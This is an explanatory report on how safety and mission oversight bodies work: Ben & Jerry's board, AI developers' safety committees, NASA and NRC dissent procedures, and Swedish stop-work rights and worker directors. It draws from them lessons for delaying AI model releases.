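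The allegations against Mittal are serious but unproven. Magnum says she created a toxic culture, favoured friends for board seats and channelled about $350,000 from the foundation to a nonprofit she had founded. Her lawyer calls this intimidation and says Unilever executives had dismissed the allegations as slander, according to News India Times' *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry’s Chair Anuradha Mittal Fostered Toxic Culture*. In her defamation case, a judge said in October that he was unlikely to throw out her claims, Eslinger reported in *Unilever May Get Suit By Ex-Ben & Jerry's Chair Moved To NY* (2026).

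The board now has five members. Cohen and his co-founder, Jerry Greenfield, are exploring a deal to separate the brand and give its employees shares, but Magnum says the brand is not for sale (Reuters, *Les fondateurs de Ben & Jerry's envisageraient une opération*). The company still speaks out on politics. In Food Processing's *While Ben Cohen Continues To Fight* (2026), a spokesperson pointed to a campaign in Washington with the slogan "Fudge Fascism" and a post criticising the Trump administration over mail-in voting. Cohen argues that the brand avoids such criticism. Nobody has reported a case in which the new directors opposed Magnum, so their independence is still untested.

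### Fried and Reiter's warning

Fried and Reiter think OpenAI and Anthropic have taken on the same risk as Unilever. Both developers raise money from investors and then let people the investors did not choose decide how much profit to give up for the mission. A goal such as benefiting humanity is too open-ended for a company to reward these "guardians" for achieving it, and where investors cannot dismiss them, they answer to nobody.

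Most critics, including Roberto Tallarita, expect directors who are not accountable to investors to give in to commercial pressure. Fried and Reiter add that such directors may also do too much, harming both investors and the mission. They cite Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, where the failed dismissal of Sam Altman endangered the company and may have hastened the departures of Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, who founded competing companies. Fried and Reiter doubt that directors accountable to investors would have caused either crisis.

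They consider Anthropic's trustees a smaller risk to investors because stockholders can overrule them, but acknowledge that this also leaves the trustees less able to protect the public. They think the danger remains at OpenAI, since the nonprofit's directors still choose their own successors.

Some of their evidence about Unilever is weaker than it looks. They write that its shares lost almost $10 billion in value around the time of the 2021 announcement, but Unilever published disappointing results in the same period, and the headline of the news report they cite gives commodity prices as the cause. They also mention the departure of Unilever's chief executive, but the report they cite links it to a failed deal with the drug company GSK and the arrival of an activist investor. There was a real backlash, though, in which at least six US states told their pension funds to sell Unilever securities.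 New York's fund alone held $111 million of its shares.

Fried and Reiter acknowledge other limits. They have evidence from only two failures, one of which came after 20 years without a public crisis, and they do not claim to know whether OpenAI's arrangement is good for society. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

The best reply is that the directors of Ben & Jerry's failed because their power was incomplete. They could veto a licence, but Unilever controlled the business and could give the licensee something better. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article written before the spin-off, blames the unchecked parent company and argues that parents should owe legal duties to such subsidiaries. Fried and Reiter themselves suggest in a footnote that the directors may have misunderstood the limits of their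 power. Misunderstanding those limits is different from having too much power, and giving investors a stronger right to dismiss directors would not have corrected the misunderstanding for the benefit of the mission.

Harm to investors is also a poor test on its own, as Fried and Reiter agree. A safety committee exists to stop some releases that investors would like. Directors whom investors could dismiss might well have avoided both crises, but they would find it harder to hold back a profitable model that mostly endangers people other than investors.

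### Does the analogy hold for a safety power?

A power limited to safety should be less likely to lead to overreach than the one at Ben & Jerry's. A committee deciding whether to release a model can ask for test results and say which result would change its mind, whereas no test could have settled whether selling ice cream in the West Bank was consistent with the company's values. A delay is also easier to reverse than a public boycott and less likely to provoke outside opposition. More than 30 US states had laws against boycotts of Israel before the 2021 announcement, but no comparable group of states punishes a company for releasing a model late.

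But the meaning of "safety" can expand, as that of "social mission" did. Ben & Jerry's contract listed priorities such as sustainable farming and allowed the mission to evolve, and Fried and Reiter argue that the directors stretched it too far. At OpenAI, they point out, the attorneys general count all actions and decisions of the safety committee's members as safety and security issues. The committee therefore has some influence over the limits of its own authority. Its members could use that influence to address a real hazard nobody foresaw, or to intervene in a contract they dislike for political reasons.

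A safety delay could also backfire. If the committee held a model for a year, researchers might leave for a company with weaker safeguards. Fried and Reiter also doubt, as Anthropic does, that restraint at one or two developers achieves much while the others continue. That objection applies most to long delays and much less to a pause of a few weeks to repair a specific safeguard, particularly if the flaw could cause harm as soon as the model is public.

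Their warning applies best to broad, unlimited powers, such as dismissing a chief executive or blocking a release indefinitely. OpenAI's committee could do such damage because its power to halt a release has no time limit. Requiring the committee to name the hazard and reconsider after a month would reduce the risk. Management might wait out the month, so the release should stay on hold until the committee has voted again.

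### How often directors object

The Axon and Ben & Jerry's cases are well known because their boards rebelled, which ordinary directors rarely do. *What Do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2013) examines minutes of board and committee meetings at 11 companies in which the Israeli government held a substantial stake. Minutes are unusually good evidence because researchers normally have to infer directors' actions from what the company did later.

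The directors disagreed with the chief executive on only 2.5 percent of the issues they discussed. They asked for more information or an update on 8 percent, and took an initiative of their own on 8.1 percent. In 63 percent of meetings, they did at least one of the three. They asked for information about three times as often as they disagreed with the chief executive. OpenAI's safety committee seems to behave similarly, having slowed releases more often by asking for data than by formally requesting a delay.

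A low rate of opposition has at least two explanations. Directors may be too deferential, or managers may drop proposals they expect the board to reject. The minutes don't contain enough information to fully separate the two, and companies partly owned by a government may not behave like a private AI developer. It is harder to explain away the finding that directors saw only one option on 99 percent of issues. A board asked to approve a release on Friday may never see a plan for a smaller release, or for one three weeks later. Letting any two directors demand a written alternative would take little work and would give directors who oppose a proposal another option to support.

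*Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* (Wei Jiang, Hualin Wan and Shan Zhao, 2016) examines directors who voted against management. It uses individual independent directors' votes at listed companies in China between 2004 and 2012, which Chinese disclosure rules had made public. It compares directors who faced the same proposal on the same board, which helps separate the director's character from the company's quality.

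Directors with more reason to care about their future careers, such as younger ones and those with a valuable reputation, were more likely to dissent. In the long run, dissenters received more seats on other boards and faced a lower risk of punishment by regulators. Their companies also benefited, even when the dissenters were outvoted, mainly because shareholders, lenders and regulators learned of the problem and responded.

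These results may not carry over to AI developers, whose boards deliberate in private. A director who votes against a dangerous release at OpenAI or Anthropic gets no public credit, and lenders and regulators don't learn of the vote. Publishing dissents six months after a release, with sensitive details removed, might give directors some of the same incentive to dissent, though it could also tempt a few to do so for show. The Chinese study is somewhat reassuring, because the market appears to have rewarded dissenters. But regulators in China could punish directors who approved misconduct, and no regulator currently punishes directors for approving the release of an unsafe AI model.

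### Choices in designing an AI ethics board

Schuett and colleagues set out five choices for a developer that wants an ethics board: its responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions and whether they are binding, and its resources. Its possible responsibilities include advising the directors, overseeing releases, reviewing how the company manages risk and receiving reports from whistleblowers. They consider the release decision one of the most important points for intervention, and suggest that a board with enough power might veto or delay a release.

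A merger agreement gave the directors of Ben & Jerry's detailed rights, but the owner changed the rules on who could serve, and a judge found that the directors could not sue in the company's name to defend the arrangement. An AI developer that gives a board a right to delay should therefore state who can enforce that right in court and bar management from changing the members' terms during a dispute. The second protection is easy to overlook because a term limit looks like routine good governance.

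Choosing members is just as difficult. Google closed its AI advisory council a week after announcing it, following protests about some of its members. Letting members choose their successors, as at Ben & Jerry's, protects them from the owner but makes it easier for a small group to fill the board with allies. A developer could have an outside body nominate candidates and the existing members choose among them.

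Advice can still matter when it comes early enough. Schuett and colleagues report that a review committee at DeepMind, now part of Google DeepMind, played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures. The committee considered the release while the company was still planning it, whereas Axon's advisers were responding to a plan their chief executive was determined to announce.

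Lack of time and expertise may limit what any of these boards can do. Schuett and colleagues warn that reviewing a company's risk management takes more time than part-time members have, and expertise that most members of an ethics board lack. A weak review could make a release more dangerous if the company's own testers are less careful because they expect the board to catch their mistakes. The developer would need to tell its testers exactly what the board checks, and keep them responsible for the rest.

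## Formal dissent at NASA and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission

NASA and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear power plants, both let staff object in writing and require a senior official to answer. The official can still go ahead, and did in the best-known cases. The people who object are usually full-time staff who know the work in detail, whereas most members of an ethics board work part-time and see only what the company shows them.

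### What Columbia's engineers could not get across

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. Foam insulation had come off the external fuel tank during launch and knocked a hole in the left wing.

Engineers who had seen film of foam striking Columbia's wing wanted pictures of the wing while the shuttle was still in orbit. The independent Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three separate requests and found that managers had not followed through on any of them. Foam had come off on many earlier flights without disaster, so managers regarded it as a maintenance problem. The board also found that managers had reversed the burden of proof. NASA normally required people to show that the shuttle was safe, but these engineers had to show that it was unsafe, which they couldn't do without pictures.

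NASA (2013) traced two reforms to the inquiry's findings: technical authorities, who are independent of the managers running a mission, and protection for dissenting opinions. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alerts addresses the burden of proof more directly than these reforms by placing it on those who want to continue.

### Technical authorities and written dissent

A NASA programme manager must consider cost and schedule as well as safety. Technical authorities are officials who set and defend technical requirements but are not responsible for the launch date. NASA (2023) listed three kinds, covering engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* describes separate lines of authority running from the Administrator, who heads the agency, to programme managers and to technical authorities. If the two sides disagree, the dispute goes up both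 lines one level at a time, as far as the Administrator if necessary.

Under NASA's *Waiver FAQs*, technical authorities can give a programme binding direction on requirements they have set. A manager who disagrees can ask for a higher-level review but cannot carry on regardless. This amounts to a right to delay, which the Administrator can override.

Other members of a team can use the dissent procedure. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process* requires that the disagreement have a sound rationale, and that the objector consider it important enough for higher management to review and specifically ask for that review. A disagreement of the form "I would not do it that way, but I can live with it" does not qualify.

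Under the NASA procedure called "Formal Dissent" since 2020, an objector first raises the objection with the team leader, supervisor or chair of the board making the decision. If that fails, management considers the objection, presented in a memorandum or orally. According to NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs*, managers must then record their decision, give it to the objector and keep it in the programme's files. An objector who is still dissatisfied can appeal to the next level, and eventually to the Administrator.

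### The "no-go" votes on STS-121

Foam came off the tank again when shuttle flights resumed in 2005. By June 2006, as NASA prepared to launch Discovery on mission STS-121, engineers were arguing about the ice-frost ramps, pieces of foam that covered brackets on the tank. Harwood (2006) reported in *Debate still rages about shuttle fuel tank foam risks* that many engineers wanted to rate the danger "probable/catastrophic", meaning that foam from the ramps would probably cause a catastrophe at some point in the shuttle's remaining 17 flights. Others thought the rating was too severe.

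At the flight readiness review, which ended on 17 June, the safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, and the chief engineer, Chris Scolese, voted to delay the launch until NASA had redesigned the ramps. Senior managers had to sign a certificate stating that they concurred with the launch. O'Connor and Scolese crossed out that statement, according to Spaceflight Now. Scolese wrote that he remained "no go based upon potential loss of vehicle". He said he would not appeal, because the crew of a damaged shuttle could shelter in the International Space Station until a second shuttle rescued them.

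The Administrator, Mike Griffin, cleared Discovery to fly. *Safety chief, top engineer discuss shuttle decision* (Harwood, 2006) reported that he did not accept the "probable/catastrophic" rating. He also had a deadline, since the government wanted the station finished and the shuttle retired by 2010. Spaceflight Now quoted him as saying that meeting it would mean taking "some programmatic risks".

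Griffin and three managers explained the decision to reporters the same afternoon, as transcribed in SpaceRef's *NASA STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing (Transcript)* (2006). Two days later, O'Connor and Scolese said in a joint statement issued through NASA (2006) that they still thought the ramps should be redesigned before the flight, but believed the crew could return safely. They had voted against the launch and then accepted that Griffin could decide otherwise, a position close to "I can live with it".

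Discovery launched on 4 July and landed safely, but that is very weak evidence that Griffin was right. If "probable" meant a one-in-two chance of losing a shuttle over 17 flights, with the same risk on each, the risk on any one flight would be about 4 percent. Discovery would then have had about a 96 percent chance of landing safely even if O'Connor and Scolese were correct. The shuttle's later flights do not show who was right either, because NASA went on to redesign the ramps.

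Griffin deserves more credit for how he made the decision than for the shuttle's safe landing. He heard the objection from the two people best placed to make it, gave his reasons in public and had a plan to save the crew. But the rescue plan was less reassuring than it sounded, because a rescue shuttle would presumably have launched with the same kind of ramps. Spaceflight Now also noted that no shuttle had flown before with a system formally classed as an "unacceptable risk", and engineers will question the purpose of that classification if managers can launch anyway.

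An AI developer could adopt a similar certificate at almost no cost. The head of safety would have to either sign for a release or cross out the words of agreement, so silence could not be taken as consent. If the directors received a copy, they would learn of a dispute even if the chief executive did not mention it.

### Starliner and Artemis II

NASA made the more cautious choice in 2024. That June, Boeing's Starliner capsule carried Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the space station on its first flight with a crew. The capsule leaked helium, and several thrusters failed as it approached the station. Boeing argued that Starliner could bring the astronauts home safely, but NASA's managers were not confident that they could predict how the thrusters would behave. On 24 August they decided to return the capsule without a crew. It landed safely in September, and the astronauts returned in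 a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

NASA could not tell in August how risky it would be to bring Wilmore and Williams home in Starliner, and it had another way to bring them back. They would probably have survived the trip in Starliner, but that doesn't make the decision against it a mistake, just as Discovery's landing didn't prove Griffin right. Because of the decision, they stayed about nine months on a mission planned to last about a week.

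In February 2026 NASA published an investigation of the flight, which it classed as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. The investigators criticised leadership and decision-making as well as the thrusters, and found that arguments about how to bring the crew home had sometimes become unprofessional. Staff still found it hard to disagree about a spacecraft that managers badly wanted to succeed, even though NASA had a formal dissent procedure and more than 20 years had passed since the Columbia accident.

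The dispute over Artemis II, a flight around the Moon with four astronauts, was about the Orion capsule's heat shield. Charred material had broken off the shield in more than 100 places when Orion returned from an uncrewed test in 2022. NASA blamed gas trapped inside the material and decided to keep the shield it had already built for Artemis II but change the capsule's path through the atmosphere.

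Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and an expert on heat shields, argued publicly that NASA did not understand the problem well enough to risk a crew. He had left the agency, so he could not use its dissent procedure. In January 2026, the new Administrator, Jared Isaacman, nevertheless invited critics to question NASA's engineers. Isaacman then confirmed the decision to fly, but Camarda was not persuaded. The crew's safe return in April shows that the shield was strong enough for that flight. The condition of the recovered shield is better evidence of how close it came to failing.

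Discovery's crew could shelter in the space station, and Starliner's crew was already there. Orion's crew had no such fallback after leaving for the Moon and had to return through the atmosphere behind the disputed heat shield, so NASA had to settle the argument before launch. Similarly, an AI company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but cannot recall weights it has published, so an objection to publishing weights deserves a longer hearing.

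### Two ways to object at the NRC

The NRC has one procedure for objecting to draft documents and another for objecting to positions it has already adopted. Before it issues a document, the staff involved normally sign to show that they agree, or "concur". Under the rules in NRC (2020), an employee who wrote, contributed to or reviewed the document can refuse to sign and file a non-concurrence. The employee's supervisor may comment, and a senior manager above the person due to sign the document considers the objection. The employee can ask for a written evaluation with reasons.

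The document normally has to wait until this process is complete. Managers are supposed to adjust the schedule, and they may not hold the delay against the employee. In an internal review, *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, Harrison (2018) noted that a manager could sign early for a "compelling reason", but recommended that the manager first consult the director of the NRC's enforcement office, which runs the procedure.

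Once the NRC has adopted a position, an employee or contractor can challenge it by filing a differing professional opinion. The rules in NRC (2023) set a goal of 135 business days, a little over six months:

1. The programme manager checks whether the opinion qualifies and may try to settle it informally.
2. A panel, normally of three people, reviews it. The objector can suggest members, and one of them should normally come from that list. The chair should normally come from another office and must not be the objector's supervisor.
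3. The panel interviews the objector, agrees a summary of the issues and writes a report, with a goal of 75 business days.
4. An office director or regional administrator decides within about 30 business days. The panel's report is not binding.
5. An employee, but not a contractor, can appeal to the executive director for operations, the NRC's most senior staff official, or in some cases to the commissioners. The goal for an appeal is 77 business days, and the decision is final.

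The panel is not allowed to consider the objector's possible motives. AI developers would be sensible to adopt this rule, because it is easier to call a colleague an alarmist than to answer their argument. An objector who wants to remain anonymous can ask a manager to file the opinion on their behalf. When the case closes, the objector can ask the NRC to publish the file, but management decides whether to do so and what to redact.

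| | NASA formal dissent | NRC non-concurrence | NRC differing professional opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it challenges | A decision or action | A draft document | A position already adopted |
| Who can use it | Team members | Employees who worked on the document | Most employees and contractors |
| Who has the last word | The Administrator, if the objector keeps appealing | A senior manager, though the employee can file a differing opinion later | The executive director or the commissioners |
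| Does the decision wait? | A programme cannot set aside a technical authority's requirement by itself | Normally yes | Normally no |

In the terms used for AI developers, non-concurrence is a right to delay a decision briefly, and a differing opinion is a right to have it scrutinized. Managers are supposed to act at once if a differing opinion appears to reveal an immediate danger. Otherwise, the NRC's position normally stands while the panel reviews the opinion, and the objector still has to carry out any tasks that follow from that position.

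### How often staff object and how long it takes

NRC staff filed 28 differing opinions between 2004 and late 2014, according to NRC (2014). By then the agency had decided 24, and one objector had withdrawn. In Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), the NRC's executive director, Mike King, said staff file about 10 objections a year or fewer through both procedures combined. The NRC makes thousands of decisions a year, so formal objections affect well under 1 percent of them.

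The few cases have often taken a long time. In 2000, the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* found that only one of the seven offices examined had met the suggested deadlines for an earlier version of the procedure, and that some disputes had gone on for years. Harrison found in 2018 that the agency's records confirmed complaints about slowness. Non-concurrences have typically taken 59 business days, about 12 weeks, and the NRC has not always met its 135-day goal for differing opinions.

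In March 2026 the NRC sharply shortened both targets, to 11 to 15 business days for a non-concurrence and 11 to 21 for a differing opinion. Congress had told the agency in the ADVANCE Act, a law meant to speed up nuclear licensing, to keep any delay from an objection in proportion to the objection's importance for safety. President Trump had also ordered reforms at the agency. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), an advocacy group, had recommended faster reviews and more ways to settle disputes without escalating them.

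King attributed the old delays to staff reviewing objections on top of their normal work. Under the new system, they work on nothing else until they finish, and they first check how much the issue matters for safety and whether the NRC has already dealt with it. Two trial cases took an average of 7.5 business days. If those cases were typical, most of the 12 weeks was waiting time, which the NRC could have removed years earlier without weakening anyone's right to object.

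Two trials are too few to establish that, and King's main evidence is about speed. Nobody has shown that the quick reviews were as thorough as the slow ones. Harrison had collected more than 400 concerns about the two procedures. People who had filed objections mostly worried about whether the procedures worked. The managers who decided those objections were mostly concerned about the time and effort involved, which the 2026 changes address first.

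But speed can help objectors too. Slow review of a non-concurrence holds up the agency's document, which hurts managers, whereas slow review of a differing opinion hurts the objector's cause by leaving the disputed position in force. If the objector is right, a good answer in one month is much better for safety than one in six.

### Did the objections change anything?

This number matters most, and it is hard to find. Harrison reported that data from the NRC's tracking systems could be used to confirm complaints about slowness but not to test the other complaints. Senior staff told him they would keep both procedures even if no objection ever changed a decision, because they valued giving staff a formal way to be heard. That is a decent reason to have a procedure, but it also makes it easy to keep one that does not work.

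*Stifling Dissent*, a comparison of federal agencies by the watchdog group POGO, found few public cases in which a dissent procedure led to change. But successes may be less visible than failures. When an employee files a non-concurrence and wins, the agency often corrects the draft before publication, and if the employee then signs it, the official copy shows no sign of the dispute.

An NRC staff paper proposed changes to reactor inspections, including the test for deciding which problems are more than minor, and recorded that an employee had filed a non-concurrence about that test. NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) records that on 25 March 2026 the commissioners approved what appears to be the same proposal. The commissioners knew that someone on the staff disagreed, so they had more information than OpenAI's directors had about the launch of ChatGPT. Although the objection was public,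 outsiders cannot tell from the approval whether it had already improved the proposal or made no difference.

### What happens to people who object

The 2000 audit found a strong belief among NRC staff that filing a differing opinion would harm their careers. By 2014 the agency found it encouraging that only 15 percent of employees said they would be unwilling to use the procedure, but most of those employees had never tried it.

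In a 2013 survey of Nuclear Regulatory Commission employees who had filed non-concurrences, three quarters reported poor performance reviews afterwards, according to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014). About 63 percent felt excluded from work activities, and 25 percent thought managers had passed them over for promotion. Utility Dive later reported that in a similar 2016 survey about differing opinions, every respondent felt both excluded and passed over.

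These surveys cannot prove retaliation. They reached few people, and those who felt badly treated may have been more likely to reply. Some would have received a poor review anyway. The NRC's own study, released with its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), found that fear of reprisal might keep staff from speaking up, but that the data did not conclusively show that reprisal was pervasive. Dave Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the agency, read the same study as proof of a "chilled work environment" (*NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, 2018).

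The NRC's study argued that perceived retaliation matters as much as actual retaliation, because an employee who wrongly believes that a colleague suffered for objecting will still keep quiet. The same is true at OpenAI, where staff cannot see why the company dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026. By 2023 the NRC had a separate policy for handling claims of retaliation, and its employees can also take safety concerns to the inspector general or Congress.

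### Michael Peck and the Diablo Canyon reactors

Michael Peck was the NRC's senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the California coast. The discovery of the Shoreline fault near the plant in 2008 led its owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, to study the local geology again. The company reported in 2011 that three nearby faults could shake the ground significantly harder than the earthquake its engineers had used to set one of the plant's main safety limits.

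Peck argued that the reactors were operating outside the limits in their licence and that the company needed an amendment to account for the new evidence. He did not claim that the reactors were about to fail. The NRC's prevailing view was that the existing licence covered the worst shock the fault could produce. Peck used both non-concurrence and a differing opinion to press his case, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Diablo Canyon*.

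He filed the differing opinion on 19 July 2013, after he had become an instructor for the agency. The panel ruled against him, New Times reported, and he appealed. The NRC rejected the appeal in its final answer, published on 10 September 2014, according to New Times' *Solid Ground*. The process took almost 14 months, and the reactors kept running throughout.

Peck had asked the NRC to make his opinion public. The Associated Press reported on it before the agency released it, and in *Diablo Canyon*, the campaign group Friends of the Earth complained about the secrecy. Internal emails from the day of the final answer include a request to make the case file available "urgently" because of the expected public interest (NRC 2014).

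Very large earthquakes are rare, so the plant's survival since then is no better evidence against Peck's dissent than Discovery's landing was against the dissent at NASA. A panel studied Peck's argument, he received reasons, a more senior official considered his appeal, and outsiders could eventually read the file, so his losing doesn't prove that the procedure ignored him. The California Public Utilities Commission says it later put him forward as a candidate for Diablo Canyon's independent safety committee, so the dispute doesn't seem to have ruined his standing outside the NRC.

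The timing was the weakest part of the process. If Peck was right, reactors ran outside their licence for more than a year while colleagues reviewed his objection. A faster review would have shortened that period, but the 2026 target of at most 21 business days looks very short for a dispute about three earthquake faults, when the panel's report alone used to have a goal of 75. The NRC could allow more time for difficult cases but require a senior manager to decide within a week whether the disputed activity should continue in the meantime.

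### What the two agencies can teach about delay

Formal dissent did not delay the launch of STS-121, because the person who could override it was ready to decide. The NRC took about 12 weeks to do a job that it later did on two occasions in under two weeks each. The length of a delay therefore depends heavily on whether someone with authority is available and whether reviewers have time to work on the objection. A developer that gave its testers a right to a written answer would need to free an engineer to examine the evidence. Otherwise, the right would slow releases without improving them.

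Neither agency's record can show whether dissent makes decisions safer. Staff tend to object to decisions that already look doubtful, and managers may take more care over those for other reasons. Disputed decisions might therefore turn out worse than the rest because objectors were good at spotting trouble, or better because managers took extra care. Some of the most important objections are never recorded, because an employee was afraid to file one or a manager fixed the problem to avoid one. Harrison made a similar point about the number of filings, which can rise or fall for good or bad reasons.

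An agency could learn more by randomly choosing some routine decisions and assigning someone to challenge them, as experiments on dissent do. It would get results sooner by counting the errors reviewers found than by counting only accidents, which would take a long time.

Both agencies also have advantages that an AI company lacks. They are public bodies, so outsiders can request their records and Congress can ask why an official ignored a warning. Peck could point to a licence and a defined earthquake, and O'Connor and Scolese had an agreed scale for rating risks. An evaluator at an AI company who thinks a model is too dangerous may first have to argue about what counts as dangerous. Under the NRC's rules, the panel and the objector agree on the question before the panel answers it. This practice would help at an AI company too.

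NASA's 2010 deadline put pressure on Griffin, but he had no competitor about to launch a space shuttle. A chief executive at OpenAI or Anthropic can cite a rival's next model as the reason for rejecting almost any objection. NASA's design was also limited because the programme managers and the technical authorities ultimately answered to Griffin. If an appeal at an AI developer ended with the chief executive, the person under the most commercial pressure would judge the case for waiting. The appeal should go on to a committee of directors with no role in the launch.

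## Workers with a legal right to stop work or sit on the board

In Sweden, a workers' safety representative who sees immediate and serious danger can stop the work before any ruling. The employer must then remove the danger or ask a government authority to rule. By contrast, Michael Peck waited almost 14 months for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's final answer, while the reactors he was worried about kept running. Workers in Germany and Finland influence decisions more slowly, through seats on some company boards. One researcher wants staff at AI companies to have as much say as investors.

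### How a Swedish representative stops work

Every Swedish workplace with at least five regular employees must have a safety representative. Under *The Swedish Work Environment Act*, the local union appoints the representative if it has a collective agreement with the employer. Otherwise the employees choose one. The term is normally three years. At a workplace without a safety committee, a union with at least one member there can also appoint an outside regional representative whose job does not depend on that employer.

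A representative can stop a task without anyone else's agreement if it involves "immediate and serious danger to the life or health of an employee". The representative must first raise the problem with the employer, unless doing so would not fix it at once. A looser test applies to people working alone, whose work the representative can stop if safety requires it.

According to *Suspension of work by safety representatives*, a guide from the Swedish Work Environment Authority (Arbetsmiljöverket), a representative who stops work tells the employer and keeps a written record of the reasons. If the employer agrees that the danger is real and fixes the problem, work resumes once the representative is satisfied, without anyone having to notify the authority.

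An employer that disagrees with the stop has to call the authority, and the work stays stopped until the authority decides. Inspectors normally visit the same day or the next, but sometimes decide by telephone. They can ban the work or let it restart immediately. Either side then has three weeks to appeal to an administrative court.

Daniel Lundblad, a regional representative for the electricians' union, twice used his power to stop work against the same solar panel installer, according to Arbetet's *Företaget struntade i skyddsombudet Daniels stopp* (2026). At a preschool, he found installers on a roof 5.5 metres high with no harnesses or railings. Swedish rules require fall protection above two metres, so he stopped the job. A few days later he stopped another of the company's jobs, at a primary school. The next day, the manager sent him photographs of proper railings there, and he lifted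 that stop.

### How often employers contest a stop

Official figures cover only the stops that employers asked the authority to review. Arbetsmiljöverket handled 112 of them in 2025, the most in five years. Its annual report also counts the requests that representatives made for the authority to act without a stop:

| Year | Contested stops | Inspections after a stop | Requests without a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
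| 2021 | 103 | 62 | 606 |
| 2022 | 103 | 47 | 485 |
| 2023 | 90 | 39 | 523 |
| 2024 | 76 | 31 | 424 |
| 2025 | 112 | 51 | 469 |

More than half of the contested stops did not lead to an inspection. In many cases the authority got the two sides to agree on a solution and never issued a ruling. The annual report does not give the number of stops the authority upheld or how long they lasted, and it leaves out stops that employers accepted, so a false alarm rate cannot be calculated. A stop that ended in an agreement may have removed a serious danger, or the representative may have backed down.

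Widespread misuse is still unlikely. Sweden had about 96,000 safety representatives in 2023, according to union figures in Arbetsmiljöverket's *Återrapportering av regeringsuppdraget om att fler ska vilja engagera sig som skyddsombud* (2024). Employers contested 90 work stoppages that year, or about one for every 1,070 representatives. If representatives often stopped work to win unrelated arguments, employers would probably have called the authority more often.

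But some representatives may be too cautious. In focus groups the authority commissioned for the same study, union participants said people turned down the role for fear of falling out with managers and colleagues. Workers in insecure jobs worried that others would see them as troublemakers. The low number of stops could therefore reflect missed hazards as well as restraint.

In 2025 the most common reasons for the stops were threats and violence, and problems with the indoor environment, which are less obvious dangers than a missing railing. Health and social care had the most contested stops, followed by education. A representative in a care home has to judge whether a resident is likely to attack someone, so the law already allows stops over uncertain dangers.

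### What keeps the delays short

The trigger for a stop is narrow, so representatives cannot stop a task for being unpleasant, badly planned or harmful over many years. For those problems, they can ask the employer for changes or an investigation. The employer must confirm the request in writing at once and answer without delay. If it does not answer, or does not deal with the request within a reasonable time, the representative can ask the authority to issue an order. In 2025, representatives used this slower route about four times as often as employers contested stops.

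An employer can also shorten a stop by fixing the danger, as the solar company did at the primary school. If it thinks the stop is groundless, a quick ruling limits the delay. The employer has to act to end the stop, so a manager who does nothing loses time. At NASA, by contrast, managers could ignore the engineers' requests for pictures of Columbia's wing, and the flight continued.

By law, representatives who stop work owe no compensation for the resulting losses, even if they were wrong. The employer may not give them worse pay or conditions because of their role. When they leave the role, they are entitled to the conditions they would have had without it. An employer that obstructs them owes damages.

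A representative's colleagues have less protection. According to LO, Sweden's main confederation of blue-collar unions, the Labour Court held in 1979 that idle workers keep full pay if the representative had good reason for the stop. Otherwise, they may lose some of it. This gives representatives a reason to be careful about stopping work, without making them personally liable for the employer's losses.

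The right to stop work doesn't help if the employer ignores the stop. A couple of weeks after Lundblad stopped work at the preschool, he drove past and saw installers on the roof again. He had not lifted the stop, and the company had not called the authority. The union reported the company to the police, but by the next day the job was finished. Lundblad, a representative since 2006, said no employer had done this to him before.

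An outside ruling can also disappoint the workers' representatives who ask for it. In December 2025, representatives at a warehouse owned by the supermarket chain Ica asked the Swedish Work Environment Authority to act on stress, unrealistic targets and real-time monitoring of workers, but did not stop the work. Arbetet's *Facket besvikna på Arbetsmiljöverket efter lagrets larm* (2026) reports that inspectors held one meeting in an office at the warehouse and another by video, then closed the case without talking to workers on the warehouse floor. An inspector found the representatives credible, but Ica had the system for assessing and correcting risks that the law required. The authority also had no power over the monitoring.

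Unions and employers disagree about who should hold the role. Unions want Sweden's regional representatives, who number about 1,500, to be able to visit every workplace with a collective agreement, even if the union has no members there. A state inquiry in 2022 found the regional system cost-effective, but parliament has repeatedly rejected this wider access, according to Daver's *IF Metall backar om portade skyddsombud* (2026). Svenskt Näringsliv, the main employers' confederation, would replace regional representatives with independent advisers, possibly attached to the authority.

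### Worker directors in Germany and Finland

A legal right to stop work lets one worker interrupt a task. Workers with seats on the board can take part in larger decisions, such as what to build and how much to invest, but a minority of worker directors cannot block a decision without support from other directors. Critics have long feared that worker directors would push up wages at the expense of profits, leading owners to invest less.

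Germany provided an unusually good test of this. Large German companies have a supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the executives. Until August 1994, the law gave workers a third of the seats at most stock corporations, including small ones. A reform then exempted new stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees but kept the rule for most existing ones. Two similar companies could therefore have different boards only because one had incorporated a few months earlier.

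Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared companies founded before and after the reform in *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021). As a check, they made the same comparison for limited liability companies, which the reform did not affect. They found that worker directors had no effect on wages or on the share of income going to workers. Investment did not fall, and if anything, companies with worker directors built up more capital.

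Finland gave workers at companies with at least 150 employees a right to representation in 1991. In *Voice at Work* (2021), Harju, Jäger and Schoefer compared how companies above and below that size changed after the law took effect. Workers did not become less likely to quit. Job security, health, wages and workers' own ratings of their jobs improved slightly at most. Companies' survival rates, productivity and use of capital rose slightly. Interviews and surveys suggested that the representatives helped managers and workers share information but did not give workers much more power.

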